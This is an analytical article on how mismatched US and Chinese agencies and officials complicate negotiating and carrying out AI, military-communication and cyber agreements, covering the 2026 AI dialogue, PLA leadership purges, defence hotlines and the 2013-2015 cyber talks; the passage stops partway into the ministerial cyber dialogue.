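# Mismatched US and Chinese agencies in negotiating and carrying out AI agreements

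## What counterparts are and how each government assigns them

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since 2024 the two governments have talked on and off about the risks of those models. Particular officials hold these talks, and particular agencies have to act on any agreement before a company, a laboratory or an army does anything differently. The two governments divide this work differently, so an official from either country who wants to discuss one part of it may find that nobody in the other government holds the same job.

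In early May 2026, a week before President Donald Trump was to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side of a proposed AI dialogue, but Beijing had not yet named his counterpart (Arámburo, 2026, *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports*). The Chinese official involved up to that point was Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The two governments agreed at the summit to hold the dialogue. In July, Chinese authorities still needed about another month of internal deliberation to decide which officials from which ministries would attend, one person familiar with the matter said in a Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

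In early September it was still unclear who would lead the Chinese side. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that it might be Vice Premier He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, who ranks above him. He Lifeng led the delegation that met Bessent in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency, presents the day as economic and trade talks, with a single sentence on AI at the end. Xi's state visit followed within the week. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

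Four and a half months passed between the first reports of Bessent's role and his first meeting with a Chinese delegation lead (the official who heads one side's team and speaks for it). Some of the delay may have been tactical, since a government that waits learns more about what the other side wants. But choosing a lead was also hard because of how the two states are structured.

### Five ways a pairing can fail

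A counterpart is the official or agency on the other side that a government treats as its equivalent in talks. No formal rules set these pairings. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Washington cannot decide alone whom it meets, because the choice of participants is part of the negotiation. A counterpart mismatch is a pairing in which the two sides differ in rank, mandate, authority, expertise or permanence, so that one cannot deliver what the other asks. Two officials with quite different titles are therefore well matched if each can deliver what the other asks.

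A difference in rank is the easiest mismatch to see. Bessent is a cabinet member and Liao Min is a vice minister, so in the spring of 2026 Bessent could presumably settle points that Liao had to refer to his superiors.

An agency's mandate is the field it is responsible for. On 20 November 2026, Bessent, whose department has no armed forces, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

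An official can have the right mandate but lack authority, meaning the power to make others comply. China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the ministries and security bodies that would have to carry out any agreement it made.

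For expertise the usual example is the first government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, writes Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. (The Asia Society analysis disagrees about the American half of this, and puts generalists on both sides of the table.)

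Permanence means that the official will still be there next time. Neither the Geneva channel nor the post of the State Department envoy who had helped lead it lasted beyond the change of US administration in January 2025.

The division into five forms is only a way to organize the material, and the forms overlap. For example, the "expertise-authority gap" described in the Asia Society analysis involves a shortfall in two forms at once, because the people who can test AI models are not the people with power over them. Even a perfect match on all five would not guarantee much if the two governments wanted different things, since engineers sent by Beijing to Geneva would still have raised export controls if instructed to.

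### The Chinese party-state

China's cabinet is the State Council, headed by the premier. It oversees the ministries, including those for foreign affairs, finance and commerce. Several vice premiers each supervise a group of ministries. The State Council and its ministries issue most of the documents that bind companies.

Political power, however, lies with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Sheehan, the Party exercises it over the ministries through Party committees inside each state organisation and through reporting lines up to Party commissions. These commissions are bodies of the Party's Central Committee, and each directs ministries in one policy area and ranks above them. The Party has never published an official list of them. Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* uses a list of ten from a Chinese online encyclopedia, which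 includes commissions for foreign affairs, cyberspace, financial and economic affairs, and science and technology. Xi heads five of them. Other senior leaders chair most of the rest, including Premier Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

A reorganisation in 2018 made the older foreign affairs, economic and cyberspace groups into commissions. Another in 2023 added commissions for finance and for science and technology. These replaced coordinating bodies under the State Council, which moved coordination in those areas from the state to the Party. The commissions have no legal enforcement mechanisms and work by telling ministries what to do. According to the Jamestown Foundation analysis, they operate outside the constitution's constraints.

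How far the commissions may go in this is unsettled, or at least not visible from outside. On 30 June 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of some two dozen members, met under Xi to review regulations for the commissions. The meeting is known mainly from a short official account, Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), which includes a warning to the commissions against taking over the functions of others. The Jamestown Foundation analysis suggests, without favoring either reading, that Xi was tightening his control of the apparatus or that other leaders were using procedure to constrain him. Foreign negotiators face the same uncertainty about which body above a ministry has the final say.

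A single Chinese organisation can also have two names, one state and one Party, which complicates matters for outsiders. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Since 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology has likewise housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the minister, Yin Hejun, directs. So when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met Yin on the sidelines of a G20 gathering in early September 2026, he was meeting both a government minister and the head of a Party office. Yin's state post makes such a meeting ordinary, but his Party post is probably a better guide to where his report of it would go.

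By convention, state bodies conduct most of China's diplomacy, and the Party's commissions do not take part. *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, the ministry's own list of duties, has it running diplomatic affairs on behalf of the state and advising the Party's Central Committee and the State Council on strategy, which it does not decide itself. The convention has loosened a little, since China listed the Central Foreign Affairs Commission among its participants at Geneva in 2024. Sheehan would like the commissions to take part more often because they hold the power. For now, he finds that across many organisations the Chinese officials best placed to engage with Americans often hold little real power, while those who hold it often lack both the experience and the inclination to deal with foreigners.

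China's armed forces answer to the Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs, and not to the State Council. The Defence Ministry does not command them.

Protocol rank is an official's formal standing, which decides whom he or she may meet as an equal. Chinese leaders hold rank in both the state and the Party. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo. Ding Xuexiang is the executive vice premier and belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven top leaders. Chen describes He Lifeng as Bessent's "protocol counterpart", although the finance minister's title is closest to Bessent's. But Ding coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors, so Beijing could either match Bessent's rank with He Lifeng or choose Ding, whose portfolio fit the subject.

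### The American departments and the interagency process

In the United States, Congress creates the departments by statute and gives each its powers. A Treasury Secretary can impose financial sanctions but cannot license chip exports, because the law gives that power to the Department of Commerce. The president may choose almost anyone to lead a delegation. That person gains the president's political backing but not the statutory powers of other departments, and so needs their cooperation.

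The US government settles on a common position across its departments through the interagency process, which normally centres on the National Security Council (NSC). Congress established the NSC in 1947, and its members today include the president, the vice president and the heads of the main departments concerned with security. Each president changes the details, but issues usually move up through committees of increasing seniority. Working-level officials from the departments draft a position, their deputy secretaries take up whatever those officials could not resolve, the cabinet members take up what the deputies could not, and the president decides the rest. NSC staff at the White House convene the meetings and write the papers.

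Like the NSC, Party commissions in Beijing coordinate ministries from above. But NSC staff also travel and negotiate, and an NSC senior director was one of the two American leads at Geneva. The equivalent Chinese official would work in the office of a Party commission, which by convention usually leaves negotiations to a ministry.

Agencies can also disagree more than their common position suggests. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent. Bessent had earlier said that the Treasury's views on chip restrictions differed from those of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. AsiaOne reports that after the summit he played down these differences, saying that all officials were committed to following the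 president's instructions. That may well be true, but a Chinese delegation that had listened to Bessent for six months would still have had reason to wonder how much of what he said bound Lutnick.

The Asia Society analysis divides American work on advanced AI into five functions (technical evaluation, national-security review, the consequences for industry, diplomacy and political authorisation) and finds that no single agency handles all five.

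The two governments also differ in how long officials stay in their posts. US secretaries, deputy secretaries and assistant secretaries are political appointees, and nearly all of them leave when a new president arrives, along with much of the NSC staff. Career civil servants stay, but they rarely have the standing to lead a delegation. Chinese officials can remain in place much longer. Zhuang Rongwen has run the Cyberspace Administration since 2018, under three successive US administrations. Chinese officials can also lose their posts unexpectedly, in purges for example, but not on a fixed four-year schedule.

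Congress limits what US agencies can do with their Chinese counterparts. It controls funding, only it can give a department a new legal power, and the Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds vote. Congress can also forbid contact. In 2011 it used a spending law to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending on bilateral cooperation with China unless a later law specifically authorised it. An official under such a ban may have the right expertise and rank but still be unable to serve as a counterpart.

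### Four tasks in one agreement

An agreement involves at least four tasks: negotiating the text, authorising it, carrying it out, and checking that both sides keep to it. A different agency can be responsible for each task.

Chinese law sets part of the division of work. Under *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which Xinhua published in English, the Party's central body for foreign affairs makes policy and supervises how others implement it (Article 9). The State Council concludes treaties and agreements (Article 12), and the National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee ratifies treaties and "important agreements" (Article 10). The Central Military Commission conducts military exchanges (Article 13). Other departments deal with foreigners within their own fields, with guidance and coordination from the Foreign Ministry (Article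 14). The president completes the ratification of treaties in line with the Standing Committee's decision, under a constitutional article reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012).

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The Foreign Ministry, or a delegation lead from another part of the State Council; the CMC in military exchanges | The State Department, the NSC staff, or whomever the president names |
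| Authorising | The Party leadership sets the line; the State Council concludes the agreement; the legislature ratifies treaties and important agreements | The president; the Senate for treaties; Congress where the agreement needs money or new law |
| Carrying out | Ministries, regulators and local governments, each in its own field; the CMC for the armed forces | The department with the statutory power |
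| Checking | The Party's foreign affairs body supervises the Chinese side; the law names no agency to check the other country | Varies with the subject; often intelligence agencies or technical inspectors |

China's handling of United Nations sanctions shows how it separates diplomacy from enforcement. When the Security Council adopts a binding sanctions resolution, Article 35 requires the Foreign Ministry to publish a notice but leaves enforcement to the relevant departments and provincial governments, each acting within its own powers. Under Article 31, the implementation of a treaty must not undermine China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. An agency that did not want foreign inspectors on its premises could cite that condition to object.

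Many agreements between leaders never go through the full sequence. The two presidents' approval was enough to authorise the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November 2026, at least as a statement of intent. But in the remarks AsiaOne reported, he named no agency on either side to carry it out or check it.

### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments and can commit them. In semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, officials usually attend in a personal capacity, alongside scholars, executives and former officials. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, involve private individuals, who often have good access to their governments and report back to them.

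All three tracks were active in the late summer of 2026. While the two governments prepared their official dialogue, participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing, including the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, discussed guardrails for AI. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks, according to a source cited by Chen.

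Unofficial tracks avoid some forms of mismatch. Protocol rank matters much less, specialists can talk to specialists, and scientists keep their university posts when a president is voted out. Several of the Chinese scientists most engaged with the dangers of advanced AI have signed joint statements with Western colleagues through such channels. The Asia Society analysis considers such people the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that a government channel will need, but notes that none of them has formal negotiating authority.

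## Military channels and who speaks for the Chinese armed forces, 1998 to 2026

The American and Chinese armed forces have had formal channels since 1998, long before the two governments began talking about AI. American officials have spent much of that time trying to reach someone who could speak for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

### Why the Secretary of Defense has no equal in Beijing

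Under US law, orders to American forces go from the president to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the commanders of forces in each region. (The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025.) The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the most senior American officer, but he advises the president and the Secretary and commands no forces.

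In China, orders run from the CMC to five theatre commands, each responsible for one region. The Defence Minister is outside this chain of command. He receives foreign visitors, attends conferences and signs agreements. Even the officers who arrange the PLA's foreign contacts belong to a CMC body, the Office for International Military Cooperation. A US Secretary who asks to speak to the minister therefore reaches a nominal counterpart who cannot give orders to Chinese forces.

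A CMC vice-chairman is closer in power to the US Secretary of Defense than China's defense minister is. But he is a serving general, usually a Politburo member, and Xi makes the final decision on anything important. The Secretary's job falls somewhere between the two Chinese posts.

The gap was smaller in 2003, when Secretary Donald Rumsfeld hosted Cao Gangchuan, who was both Defence Minister and a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), as Kan (2014) records in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a history written for Congress. From 2007 the minister was an ordinary member of the CMC, and since October 2023 he has not been a member. Dong Jun, an admiral who became minister that December, received neither a CMC seat nor the rank of state councillor, although his three predecessors had held both. China Brief's *Assessment of PLA Leaders at the End of 2024* calls this an apparent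 demotion for the whole ministry. It cites two RAND researchers who think Dong may have to report to Xi through a vice-chairman or even an ordinary CMC member.

### The maritime agreement and the telephone link

On 19 January 1998 US Secretary of Defense William Cohen and Chinese Defence Minister Chi Haotian signed what became known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) provides for the two defence ministries to meet every year, normally for two or three days, to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that encounter each other at sea. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes officers who work at sea. The two sides can agree on special meetings through defence attachés or diplomats. Details of the talks stay confidential, and a side that cannot attend need only give written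 notice.

The delegations were well matched in rank and expertise. At the third annual meeting, in April 2002, a representative of US Pacific Command sat opposite Rear Admiral Zhou Borong, deputy chief of staff of the Chinese navy, according to a statement distributed by the Office of International Information Programs (2002), a US government information service. Their weakness was a limited mandate, which let them discuss how to avoid a collision but not settle whether American reconnaissance planes should be flying near China's coast. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, as Pacific Command is now called, describes the talks as not designed to resolve disagreements. The agreement did not create a telephone line for emergencies.

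On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. For much of the first day, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to return his calls, although he was a retired admiral who had headed Pacific Command when Cohen signed the maritime agreement.

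The mismatch in those first hours was in authority. Officials at the Foreign Ministry or the Defence Ministry could have answered the telephone, but they could hardly have said anything useful until the leadership had heard the PLA's account and agreed on a position. China's later decisions were political, and a better-placed counterpart would not have changed them. The PLA held the 24 crew members for 11 days, and Jiang Zemin, who was both president and CMC chairman, demanded an apology and compensation. Washington made political choices too. According to Kan, a Defense Department memo of 30 April outlined a suspension of contacts with the PLA, the White House objected, and Rumsfeld eventually approved contacts case by case.

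When Secretary Robert Gates visited in November 2007, the PLA agreed to a hotline that Washington had wanted for years. Later that month China barred American minesweepers in distress, and then the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, from Hong Kong. The two sides still signed the defence telephone link agreement on 29 February 2008.

The link connects the Pentagon to the Chinese Defence Ministry, which commands no forces. Staff have to arrange calls beforehand, and either side can decline. In 2015 the two militaries negotiated an annex to "improve and normalize" its use in a crisis. The annex does not seem to have helped much. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung in empty rooms.

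### Refused calls and meetings, 2021 to 2024

In early 2021, Lloyd Austin, Biden's Secretary of Defense, tried to bypass China's Defence Minister, Wei Fenghe, by asking to speak to General Xu Qiliang, the senior CMC vice-chairman and a member of the Politburo. Wei was one of four ordinary members of the commission, according to CSIS's *How Did the 20th Party Congress Impact China's Military?* According to press reports that May, China had refused three requests. Chinese sources replied that Wei was Austin's counterpart and that asking for Xu breached protocol.

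This is the clearest mismatch in the record. Beijing wanted to pair officials by title and Washington by power, and each had a reasonable case. Austin's predecessor had dealt with Wei, which supported Beijing's position. But Guo Boxiong, a CMC vice-chairman, had visited the United States in July 2006, and Xu's successor, Zhang Youxia, received Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in August 2024. Chinese leaders evidently make exceptions to protocol when they want to, so holding to it in 2021 was partly a choice. Austin eventually gave way and spoke to Wei in April 2022.

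That August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling planned talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. The US and Chinese participants in these channels were reasonably well matched. The Foreign Ministry, which does not command the armed forces, announced all three cancellations.

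On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei. China declined the call, although accounts of the episode often describe it as unanswered. The Chinese Defence Ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, so the decision was political. Even an accepted call might not have achieved much, because Wei had left the CMC, which commands the PLA, at the Party congress the previous October and was due to hand over his ministry in March.

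Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, did have a seat on the Central Military Commission. But he had been under American sanctions since 2018, when the State Department penalised him and the PLA equipment department he then headed for buying Russian weapons. China refused a meeting between Li and Austin at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, and the two men only shook hands. The Pentagon correctly argued that the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but Austin had no power to lift them. The authority mismatch was on the American side, much as it was when the Justice Department indicted PLA officers in 2014. In both cases, another department had acted against Chinese officers and the Pentagon had to deal with the consequences. Beijing could still have let Li meet Austin, but it made lifting the sanctions a condition.

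Li lost his posts in October 2023. China had no defence minister when Biden and Xi agreed the following month to restore high-level military contacts, and it did not appoint Dong Jun until 29 December, as Associated Press' *China appoints new defense minister* (2023) reported. The first senior conversation was therefore between General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of the CMC's Joint Staff Department.

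On 10 September 2024 (still the 9th in Hawaii), Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command. This was the first call between theatre commanders and, on paper, the best match the two militaries had managed, because each man commanded forces in the South China Sea and could change how those forces behaved. But Paparo was responsible for the whole region, while Wu's command did not include the Taiwan Strait, the most dangerous stretch of water. To discuss the Strait, Paparo would have needed a second call with the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for it.

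Two months later Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described the refusal as the first breakdown in a year. China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The PLA had also suspended exchanges after notifications of arms sales in October 2008 and January 2010. Dong and Austin had met in Singapore that May with the same ranks and the same gap in authority, so the mismatch cannot explain why only the first meeting took place.

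### What section 1201 forbids

American law limits what officers can do even when a meeting takes place. In October 1999, Congress enacted section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000. Under its wording in the U.S. Code (2006), the Secretary of Defense "may not authorize" any military exchange or contact with the PLA that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve areas. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, joint warfighting experiments and access to the Defense Department's laboratories. Some areas are very broad, such as other advanced capabilities of the armed forces. Search and rescue and humanitarian work are exempt.

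The section still applies. In early 2026, govinfo, the US government's publishing service, carried it as a note in the US Code, with amendments Congress made in 2009 and 2011. The section is looser than the 2011 ban on NASA's cooperation with China, because the Secretary judges whether a particular contact creates a risk. It plainly allows talks about how to use a telephone line, but would almost certainly rule out a demonstration of how an American targeting system works.

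Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that nothing had done as much lasting harm to the military relationship as the law. This seems exaggerated. The Chinese navy took part in RIMPAC, the large US-led naval exercise off Hawaii, in 2014 while the law was in force, and none of the calls described above was refused because of it. The PLA has listed the law among its reasons for suspending exchanges, but it also listed arms sales to Taiwan and American reconnaissance flights. The law's main effect is to discourage American officers from discussing the technical details that specialists on each side would need to check what the other was telling them.

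### The Central Military Commission after the purges

The Party congress of October 2022 chose a CMC of seven men. Since then investigations into corruption and disloyalty have removed most of them.

| Member in October 2022 | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state CMC post in August 2026 |
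| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion from the Party in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member; Defence Minister from March 2023 | Lost his posts in October 2023 |
| Liu Zhenli | Member; chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state CMC post in August 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Member; head of political work | Lost his position at the end of 2024 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member; head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

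The commission has a Party version and a state version. On 28 August 2026 the legislature's standing committee dismissed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state version, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). Reuters noted that the Party had not publicly removed them from its own version. This made little practical difference, because in July Michigan Public's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) already counted only two active members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the Party promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one remaining general, to the Politburo in late October.

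The Defence Minister is still not a member of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Wei and Li, the two ministers Austin tried to deal with between 2021 and 2023, have both fallen in the purges, as has Liu Zhenli, who took Brown's call in 2023. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* traces these purges. A US Secretary who insisted today on speaking to a CMC vice-chairman could ask only for Zhang Shengmin, who spent years running the commission's anti-corruption body, work far removed from commanding a fleet or buying autonomous weapons.

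Leadership is also unsettled one level down. In August many senior PLA posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to observers in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) describes how outsiders worked out in November who the new theatre commanders were from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. An American admiral hoping to repeat Paparo's call could not have looked up the name of the officer to contact.

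### The channels of 2025 and 2026

The two governments have nonetheless agreed on more military contact. Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur in the autumn of 2025 and announced afterwards that they had agreed to set up channels between the two militaries to prevent and calm incidents. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two militaries promised to finish a memorandum soon on preventing crises and communicating during them.

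The official Chinese list of results from that visit, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places the AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents together as item seven. The military memorandum comes in a separate paragraph after the numbered items. The list names no agency for the AI channel and does not connect it to the armed forces. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese readout came from the Foreign Ministry and was short on detail.

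Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to continue the military work. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), a repost of the Department of War's summary, lists the leads as Cynthia Carras, the department's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation. The American summary calls the meeting annual, but it was the fourth by the Chinese count and the first seems to have been in October 2020, so the group has missed some years.

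Carras and Wang are fairly evenly matched, since both are regional specialists at the working level. Wang's office is part of the CMC, so he has more direct access to the command than the Defence Ministry's title suggests. They can draft a memorandum, but neither can promise that a commander will answer the telephone during a crisis. Neither side's account of the meeting reports that anything was signed. When asked on 13 November whether Hegseth and the Pacific commander would soon visit China, the Chinese Defence Ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026).

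### Commitments on military AI

The two presidents are the only counterparts who each have full authority over their own armed forces, so the Defence Minister problem does not arise between them. That probably explains why both commitments on military AI so far, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the November 2026 understanding on human involvement, came from leaders' meetings.

The problem returns when the commitment has to be carried out. On the American side, the Secretary can turn a president's promise into a binding directive, and the Pentagon's AI offices can help write it. On the Chinese side, the order would have to come from the Central Military Commission (CMC). The Foreign Ministry, which usually negotiates such texts, cannot issue the order or demand to see it. Neither can the Defence Minister, whom a Secretary would naturally ask about it. American officials might therefore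 never learn whether the PLA had received any order, even if Beijing had agreed in good faith.

An accident would be harder still. Suppose that a Chinese drone operating under its own software rammed an American ship. The Secretary would first ask whether an officer had ordered it or the software had failed, and for the first few hours probably only the theatre command and the unit concerned would know. In 2001, when the pilot was human, the Americans spent much of the first day waiting for a returned call. The September agreements leave open whether such a case belongs to the AI incident channel or to the military memorandum. To be useful here, the memorandum should explicitly cover autonomous systems and name duty officers at the theatre commands who may pass on basic facts before Beijing has settled its position. Sharing facts that early is a lot to ask of the PLA, particularly of officers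 who have watched their superiors disappear.

Section 1201 would allow all of this, because exchanging facts about an accident exposes very little. It would hinder any work that required engineers to compare how their systems select targets or to test each other's safeguards. So for now, the realistic military commitments are statements of policy, notifications and calls after an incident, which officers can carry out without showing each other the technology.

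More ambitious work would need a PLA counterpart who has technical staff and a secure position, and the purges have made such a person hard to find. A new CMC is due in the autumn of 2027, and by the time its members have settled in, the Trump administration will have about a year left in office.

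## Cyber talks, 2013 to 2018

The two governments have tried before to regulate conduct in a technology that changed faster than diplomacy usually does. From 2013 they negotiated over hacking, first through diplomats and later through law enforcement agencies. The main American complaint was the same both times, so these talks are the closest thing on record to a test of how much the choice of counterpart matters. The test is imperfect because American pressure on Beijing grew considerably in between.

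### The diplomats' working group

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report tracing years of theft from companies to the PLA's Unit 61398, as FireEye, which later bought Mandiant, recounts in *Redline Drawn* (2016). In April the two governments set up a cyber working group. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing, a Foreign Ministry official, led its first meeting that July, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. Painter also brought Eric Rosenbach, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to an AP story in the Washington Free Beacon, *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013).

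Some of the agenda suited diplomats well. According to Arms Control Today (2013), China had dropped its opposition at a United Nations meeting in June and agreed with the United States that existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to cyberspace. Painter and Dai could discuss what this agreement meant.

But Washington mainly wanted to stop the thefts, which it blamed on soldiers. The PLA takes its orders from the CMC, so Dai could not tell Unit 61398 to stop and probably had no independent way to find out what it was doing. Painter had a similar problem with the National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had just told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had run more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but neither Painter nor Rosenbach ran it.

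The two governments also disagreed about which kinds of spying were legitimate. Washington considered spying for national security normal but spying to help companies illegitimate. In June 2014 a Chinese vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, rejected this distinction as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five PLA officers. Prosecutors said they had stolen secrets from nuclear power, metals and solar companies to benefit Chinese state-owned firms, DW's *China summons US ambassador* reported. China's Foreign Ministry suspended the cyber working group the same day. The ministry spoke for the PLA, but only to deny the accusation. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), its spokesman said that the Chinese military had never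 taken part in the cyber theft of trade secrets.

American officials hoped to revive the group when Secretary of State John Kerry travelled to Beijing in July, but they failed, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). Beijing had demanded that Washington withdraw the indictment, and Kerry had no power over prosecutors. The White House could presumably have considered the harm to the talks before the charges became public.

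### Meng Jianzhu in Washington

In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. Two months later American officials said that Chinese hackers had taken the background investigation files of more than 22 million current and former federal employees. By Washington's own definition this was ordinary espionage, but it added to the tension. In late August newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies over commercial theft, weeks before Xi's first state visit to the United States.

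Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, whom China Daily (2015) described as Xi's special envoy. Meng was a Politburo member and head of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees the police, the courts and the civilian intelligence service. He brought senior officials from the Ministry of Public Security (the national police), the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the Cyberspace Administration, according to The Diplomat (2015).

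Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson hosted Meng. Johnson assembled officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies to meet the Chinese delegation, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Meng also met the FBI director and the national security adviser, Susan Rice. The Treasury's presence was useful because it administers sanctions.

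This was an unusually strong pairing. Party commissions normally leave negotiation to ministries, but Meng, who headed one, negotiated in person. He had authority over two of the ministries concerned and brought a message from Xi. He did not command the PLA, but he was there on behalf of Xi, who did.

The two sides still barely finished in time. The details remained open on 11 September, the night before Meng was due to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). A group of junior Chinese officials hurried to the White House grounds at 9 p.m. but could not get past the Secret Service gatehouse. About two dozen officials and interpreters from both sides then worked in a hotel until 3 a.m. The Americans wanted Xi to say publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. This nearly wrecked the deal because China had always denied doing so. Beijing eventually agreed,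 and the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

Two former American officials who took part told the newspaper that fear of sanctions had made the Chinese give way. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told PBS the same at the time. Meng's rank and remit allowed China to settle the matter in four days, but it seems to have wanted to settle because of the threat of sanctions.

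### The commitment of September 2015

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The wording is the same in the White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

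Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, writes that this was the first time a Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction between commercial and security hacking. Two months later the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, adopted nearly identical language. But neither president explained where commercial hacking ended and security hacking began. The word "knowingly" also left room for denial, since a government can always say it did not know.

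The two presidents also created a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would co-chair it for the United States, and China would appoint an official of ministerial rank. Their main job was to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. A hotline would let officials escalate problems with those requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms of state behaviour.

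### The ministerial dialogue

China chose Guo Shengkun, the Minister of Public Security and a state councillor, a rank between minister and vice premier. Washington needed two cabinet members to match his mandate, because the Justice Department investigates and prosecutes hackers and Homeland Security helps protect networks.

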